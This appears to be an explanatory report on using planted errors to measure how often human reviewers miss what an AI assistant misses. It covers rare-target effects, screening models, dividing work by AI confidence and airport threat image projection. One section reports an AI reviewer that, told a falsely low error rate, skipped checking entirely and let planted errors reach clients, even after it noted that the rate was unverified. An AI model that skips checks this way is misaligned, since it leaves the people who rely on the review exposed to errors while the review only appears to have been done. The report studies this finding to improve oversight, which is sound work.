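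Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. After many pictures without a target, people may press the "no target" key out of habit and realise their mistake a moment later. When people could correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They used more complex pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, and found that people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when they could correct their answers.

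Hasty key presses therefore explain only part of the effect. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced much of the rest to caution. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

A standard model of detection shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of clean passages. If the reviewer starts requiring evidence one standard deviation stronger before flagging a passage, the catch rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 2%. The reviewer can still tell errors from clean passages as well as before, but now misses 50% of errors instead of 16%. Readers can notice this kind of shift if a planted-error study reports false alarms as well as misses.

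Checking a contract or a code change takes minutes, while searching a picture takes seconds. The reviewer can also go back to an earlier page, so quick wrong key presses should matter less. Growing caution could still matter a great deal. Evans and colleagues also found the effect outside the laboratory, in breast screening.

### An AI reviewer that checked everything or nothing

In October 2026, Lijo tested how an AI reviewer responds to the error rate it expects. Another AI model drafted briefs with nine figures each, taken from three companies' financial filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the correct figures one at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and an error reaching the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which saves time on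 average only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error.

In 120 reviews, Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure. Overall, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the reviews. Checking only a few figures would have been worthwhile, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

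In 40 reviews, Lijo then told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3%, when it was actually 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of them, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it checked at least something in all 40 reviews, and no errors got through. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 further reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

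The AI reviewer was no worse at recognising errors when it expected few of them. Every time it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed the other wrong figures because it hadn't looked up the lines that exposed them.

For an AI reviewer like this one, a study with many planted errors would give a useless estimate of everyday performance. The reviewer would catch every error at a stated error rate of 10% or more. At 2%, it would probably miss most errors, because a review with no lookups catches nothing. Lijo's experiment doesn't confirm this directly, since none of the briefs in the 2% condition contained an error.

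The result also depends on the instructions, which gave all the numbers needed to work out whether checking was worthwhile. Lijo stresses that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. People are rarely told an exact error rate and the penalty for each mistake, and the searchers in Wolfe's experiments missed rare targets even though they looked at every picture.

### Comparing planted errors with natural ones

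The most useful check on a planted-error study is to give the same reviewers some natural errors that were discovered later. These might be bugs that developers fixed after release or mistakes that led scientists to withdraw a paper. The experimenter takes the uncorrected version of each document, runs the assistant on it and mixes it in with the documents that contain planted errors. If reviewers miss similar shares of the planted and natural errors of the same kind that the assistant missed, readers have much better reason to trust the planted results.

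Collecting natural errors is slow. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and ended with 357 usable bugs. They excluded 343 because the old code wouldn't compile without substantial repairs, 399 because no test could reproduce the bug, and 80 because they couldn't separate the fix from other changes.

Scientific papers have other problems as a source of real errors. Xi and colleagues note that withdrawal notices often don't identify the exact error, and that withdrawn papers may contain further mistakes because many were never peer reviewed. Readers' comments on PubPeer, a website for criticising published papers, can be based on misunderstandings. One team sorted through such material by hand and obtained 91 errors from 83 papers.

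The comparison is even harder when the assistant makes few errors. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with the drafting model's own errors, but the model made none in 140 briefs.

Natural errors also have a bias that depends on how people found them. An error found after publication had already escaped the original reviewers, so it is probably harder to catch than most. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study had the opposite bias, because a rater had already caught every one. Researchers who include both sorts can check whether their planted errors fall between them in difficulty, but neither sort includes errors that nobody has found.

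### Can experts tell which errors are planted?

A check that takes less work is to show experts a mixture of planted and natural errors, point out each one and ask whether it was planted. Experts who can tell them apart may be able to explain which signs they used, such as a change in style or a number that appears twice. Each planted error should be matched with a natural one of the same kind. Otherwise, experts could do well just by noticing that most of the omissions, say, are planted.

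The researchers who checked a sample of the errors for Xi and colleagues had to decide whether each error was valid, which is a different question from whether planted errors stand in for real ones. A planted error can be a genuine mistake and still look nothing like one a scientist would make.

The test needs a fair number of judgements. If experts are right in 50 out of 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 60%, so they might still have a modest ability to tell planted errors from real ones. Even if experts could not tell them apart at all, that would show only that planted errors look natural once someone has pointed them out, not that they are as hard to find as real ones.

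### Reporting several mixes

Since the real mix is usually uncertain, a study can report its results under several. With the miss rates from the earlier example, the conditional miss rate changes as follows:

| Omissions as a share of real errors | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 38% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 51% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 62% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 67% | 26.8% |

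The conditional miss rate rises with the share of errors that are omissions, and it rises fastest when omissions are rare. An organisation that doesn't know whether omissions make up 2% or 10% of its errors can't tell whether its reviewers miss a quarter or more than a third of the errors the assistant leaves. If it knows only that the share is between 50% and 75%, the uncertainty hardly affects the estimate.

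Reviewers missed 20% of the planted wrong numbers and 70% of the planted omissions, so their miss rate for any mix of the two would be between 20% and 70%. An organisation that would accept a 70% miss rate doesn't need to know its error mix. But these limits apply only if it makes no other kinds of error and its reviewers miss natural errors of each kind as often as they missed the planted ones.

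## How should the estimate change who checks what?

Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants, and its staff fix every error that the assistant or the reviewers report. Assistant A misses 10% of errors, and reviewers miss 80% of those, so 8% of all errors remain. Assistant B misses 20%, but reviewers miss only 20% of those, so 4% remain. Although Assistant B misses more errors, it leads to fewer in the finished work as long as reviewers miss less than 40% of the ones it misses.

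*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that training an AI model for accuracy alone can produce a worse human-AI team. It recommends improving the model's answers where people will accept them, even if its answers get worse where people will solve the problem themselves. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), AI assistance helped less on a task where the AI's errors correlated strongly with people's, though the tasks differed in other ways. The system in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) switches between specialised models. It raised the accuracy of human-AI teams by up to 9% over a standard model, even though each specialised model was less accurate than the standard one.

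### False alarms and reading time

Assistant B may still be the wrong choice if it raises many more false alarms. Suppose the material contains 1,000 errors and reviewers need five minutes to check each flag.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 900 | 800 |
| False alarms | 500 | 3,000 |
| Hours spent checking flags | 117 | 317 |
| Errors left after review | 80 | 40 |

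Using Assistant B takes 200 extra hours and prevents 40 extra errors, or five hours per error. Five hours is little time to spend preventing a wrong drug dose, but a lot to spend preventing a misspelt comment in a program.

Assistant B also depends more on people reading what it didn't flag. If busy reviewers read only half of the unflagged material, and errors are spread evenly through it, 9% of errors remain with Assistant A and 12% with Assistant B. Assistant B is safer only if reviewers read more than about 71% of the unflagged material. Assistant A is the better choice for a team that mostly works through the flags.

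The same trade-off applies to each flag. OpenAI wants its code-review tool to show the findings that maximise:

chance of being correct × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being correct and would save 60 minutes if it is. Checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. Showing the finding then saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. But if the reviewer would have caught 80% of such errors anyway, the expected saving drops from 30 minutes to 6, and showing the finding loses an average of 4 minutes. An assistant should therefore have a lower threshold for flagging the kinds of error that its reviewers tend to miss.

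### A model with easy and difficult cases

So far, reviewers have accepted every correct flag. Strigini and colleagues dropped that assumption in their model of breast screening, which covers only women who have cancer. The model divides the cancers into classes and calculates the reader's miss rate in each from two cases: the tool caught the cancer, or it didn't. It then averages the classes according to how common they are:

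reader's miss rate = sum over classes of class share × [(tool's catch rate × reader's miss rate when the tool catches) + (tool's miss rate × reader's miss rate when the tool misses)]

They illustrated it with invented figures that they considered realistic in scale.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
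| Tool's miss rate | 7% | 41% |
| Reader's miss rate when the tool catches | 14% | 40% |
| Reader's miss rate when the tool misses | 18% | 90% |
| Difference between the reader's two rates (*t*) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader's overall miss rate | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Averaging the last row, weighted by either the trial mix or the field mix, gives the reader's miss rate in that setting. Strigini and colleagues then supposed that engineers could cut the tool's misses to a tenth of what they were, but only for one class of cancer.

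| | Trial | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Tool improved on easy cancers | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Tool improved on difficult cancers | 0.198 | 0.171 |

Improving the tool on easy cancers barely helps, although they make up 90% of cancers in the field, because the reader's miss rate on them depends little on whether the tool caught them. The index *t* is the difference between the reader's miss rate on cancers the tool missed and on cancers it caught. The benefit of an improvement is the class's share of cancers multiplied by the drop in the tool's miss rate and by *t*, which gives 0.9 × 0.063 × 0.04, or 0.002, for easy cancers and 0.1 × 0.369 × 0.50, or 0.018, for difficult ones.

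Testing the tool by itself would lead to the opposite choice. In the field, the original tool misses 10.4% of cancers. Improving it on easy cancers would lower that to 4.7%, while improving it on difficult cancers would lower it only to 6.7%. The version improved on easy cancers would score better but give patients about an eighth as much benefit as the other version.

Under the model, readers in this example would still miss 16.6% of cancers in the field even if the tool marked every one, because they would dismiss some correct marks. With the original tool, about three-quarters of the cancers readers miss are ones the tool marked. Training readers to judge marks better could therefore prevent more misses than improving the tool would.

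Calculating the field result from the tool's average miss rate and the average *t* understates the risk, giving 17.5% instead of 18.9%. The two figures differ because the tool fails most often on the cancers where *t* is highest. This 1.4-point difference is a covariance, like the one for two checkers who find the same errors hard.

### When the index misleads

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high *t* may reflect mixed difficulty rather than the tool's strong influence on the reader. If a class contains some easier cancers that both the tool and the reader usually catch and some harder ones that both usually miss, *t* will be high even if readers ignore the tool.

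In the 2004 breast-screening experiment, *t* was 0.42 (61% minus 19%) for readers who saw the tool's marks, but the same gap was 0.33 among readers who never saw them. Most of *t* therefore seems to have come from the films rather than the marks. If a better tool marked the cancers this one left unmarked, readers would probably still miss more than 19% of them.

For a cleaner test, an experimenter could change the tool's output on purpose, showing the same film to some readers with a correct mark and to others without it. Any difference between the groups would then come from the mark.

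The other warning is that readers may become less attentive if they sense that the tool has improved. The predictions above assume that readers' miss rates stay fixed. If readers began to miss every cancer left unmarked by the version of the tool improved on difficult cases, their miss rate in the field would be 22%, higher than the 19% with the original tool.

Strigini and colleagues thought screening might be partly protected from this. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so a reader would encounter a cancer that the original tool missed in at most about one case in a thousand, too rarely to notice that the tool had improved. Programmers get feedback much faster. OpenAI's code-review tool checks all the company's internal code changes, and Trębacz and colleagues identify over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

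### Where to send a scarce expert

An organisation that can add some expert time should usually use it to look for the kinds of error with the highest joint miss rate. In the earlier example, the assistant and reviewer both missed 18 of the 900 wrong numbers and 35 of the 100 omissions, so an expert would have more omissions than wrong numbers left to find.

The choice also depends on how well and how quickly the expert works. Suppose that checking for all the omissions takes 100 hours and catches 40% of the 35, while rechecking all the numbers takes 50 hours and catches 90% of the 18. The expert then finds 14 omissions, about one every seven hours, or 16 wrong numbers, about one every three hours. Rechecking the numbers is the better use of time unless an omission does more than twice as much harm as a wrong number.

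Another option is to add a second checker, ideally the one that catches the most errors that currently get past both the assistant and the reviewer, regardless of overall accuracy. Assistant A and its reviewers leave 80 errors out of 1,000. One new checker might catch 90% of all errors but only 8 of those 80. Another that catches only 50% of all errors but 40 of the 80 would be five times as useful here. Strigini and colleagues similarly argued that a screening tool that was especially good at finding the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it was much worse on most others.

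An organisation can also stop using the assistant for kinds of error where it makes reviewers miss more. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 30% of omissions. The assistant flags 40% of omissions, and aided reviewers miss 5% of those it flags and 55% of those it doesn't. Aided reviewers then miss 35% overall (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 55%), so they would do better without it. The organisation has to withdraw help for all omissions, because nobody knows which ones the assistant missed. Reviewers also need to know that the assistant no longer reports omissions, or they may assume that no flags means no omissions. A milder option is to hold back its comments on omissions until reviewers have recorded their own.

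### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

Strigini's model requires someone to sort cases into kinds. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead divide the work by how confident the AI is. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and needs an AI whose probabilities are calibrated. This means that of the statements the AI rates as 70% likely to be true, 70% are true.

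They measure *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people get right when the AI tells them the probability is *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *V*(*x*) is at least that high, the person should make the decision; otherwise, the AI should. They call *V* a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs no other information about how people behave.

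To estimate *V*, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 online participants judge 30 statements each, based on Wikipedia, with probabilities from GPT-4o. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly improved on its estimate. When the AI put it below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. The researchers then tested, with new participants, several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI.

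| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with it | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with it | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy used less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no significant difference, though it may in other settings and can even do harm. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which a less precise AI signal led to better overall accuracy because people given the more precise signal put in less effort.

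Because *V* describes people rather than a particular AI, the researchers reused it to predict results for a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search. The model alone would be right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of work between people and the model would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of statements instead of 46%. Letting people make every decision with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

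These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which isn't quite true if people and the AI find the same cases hard. People who saw no probability were right 1.6 percentage points more often than the method predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were easier for them too. The error was small in this experiment, but it could be much larger where people and the AI more often fail on the same cases. The forecast for the newer model also assumes that people would respond to a given probability in the same way if it came from a better AI, and Strigini and colleagues warned that they might not.

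*V* also mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Suppose the AI is 90% confident. If people agree with it 90% of the time when it is right and correct it 30% of the time when it is wrong, they are right in 84% of cases. They are also right in 84% of cases if the two figures are 92% and 12%. *V* is the same in both examples, although the conditional miss rate is 70% in the first and 88% in the second.

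Automating the cases where the AI is confident maximises the number of correct answers, but then nobody checks its confident mistakes. That is reasonable if every mistake does about as much harm as any other. Where a confident mistake could be disastrous, an organisation could still have people check a random sample of the automated cases.

### Planting errors in live work

Any of these decisions can go out of date, so organisations need new estimates. Airports get them by planting threats in everyday work. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When the security officer (or "screener") presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was planted. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported the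 UK's regulated TIP programme for over 20 years.

Besides measuring performance, planting threats and giving quick feedback should keep screeners alert, because real bombs are extremely rare and people tend to miss rare targets. In one-off studies, errors are more common than at work. Planting continuously avoids this problem because the rate of threats in the test is then the rate at work.

The largest study of its accuracy is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted images. As with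 planted bugs in software, the scores are better for comparing people than for predicting how many real threats get through.

Scoring individuals reliably takes many planted errors. In the first six months, an airport screener had to see 93 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last six months, the number had risen to 189. Reaching 90%, a level suitable for decisions about someone's job, would then have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. The average catch rate had risen, which left less room for screeners to differ. Buser and colleagues can't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average catch rate nears 90%.

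Some planted images also look fake. For example, a bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one in six images. They estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7% if none of the images had a misaligned threat. The flaws were much more common on loose items in trays than in bags, so planting more threats in moderately full bags would reduce them.

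Screeners may also conclude a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no planted threat. This is one reason Buser and colleagues don't want planted images to replace covert tests. Their data also had no usable count of false alarms.

### Applying the method to AI assistants

The X-ray machines in that study had no automatic explosive detection, so the results don't include a conditional miss rate. To estimate one in live work, an organisation would have to record what both the assistant and the reviewer did with each planted error. A team that handles 10,000 documents a year and plants an error in 2% of them would plant 200 errors. If the assistant missed 20% of those, the team would have 40 misses a year, enough only for the wide interval calculated earlier.

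Planting errors is also riskier in documents than on an X-ray screen. A planted bomb is only an image that the system removes after the screener responds, but a wrong dose planted in a reply to a patient is a real error until someone takes it out. If 8% of the 200 errors planted each year get past both the assistant and the reviewer, 16 will be sent unless the system restores the original text first. A clinic might decide that even a small chance of that step failing is too high, and plant errors only in practice messages.

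The organisation should repeat the estimate when a supplier updates the model, because the new version may miss different errors. The easiest step is to run the new version on a saved set of planted errors. Suppose the old version missed 40 of 200 errors, and the new one misses 25, including 10 that the old one caught. If unaided reviewers have already checked all 200, the organisation can recalculate their conditional miss rate without new reviews. It can't do this for aided reviewers, because they saw correct flags on those 10 errors and might have missed them without the flags. A hospital that approved the old version using a pass-or-fail limit on shared errors would need to apply that limit to the new one.

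Continuing to plant errors can also detect reviewers becoming complacent while the model stays the same, but only if the change is large. With 200 planted errors a year and a joint miss rate of 8%, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 13%. A year's results would probably reveal a doubling of the rate, but not a rise to 10%.
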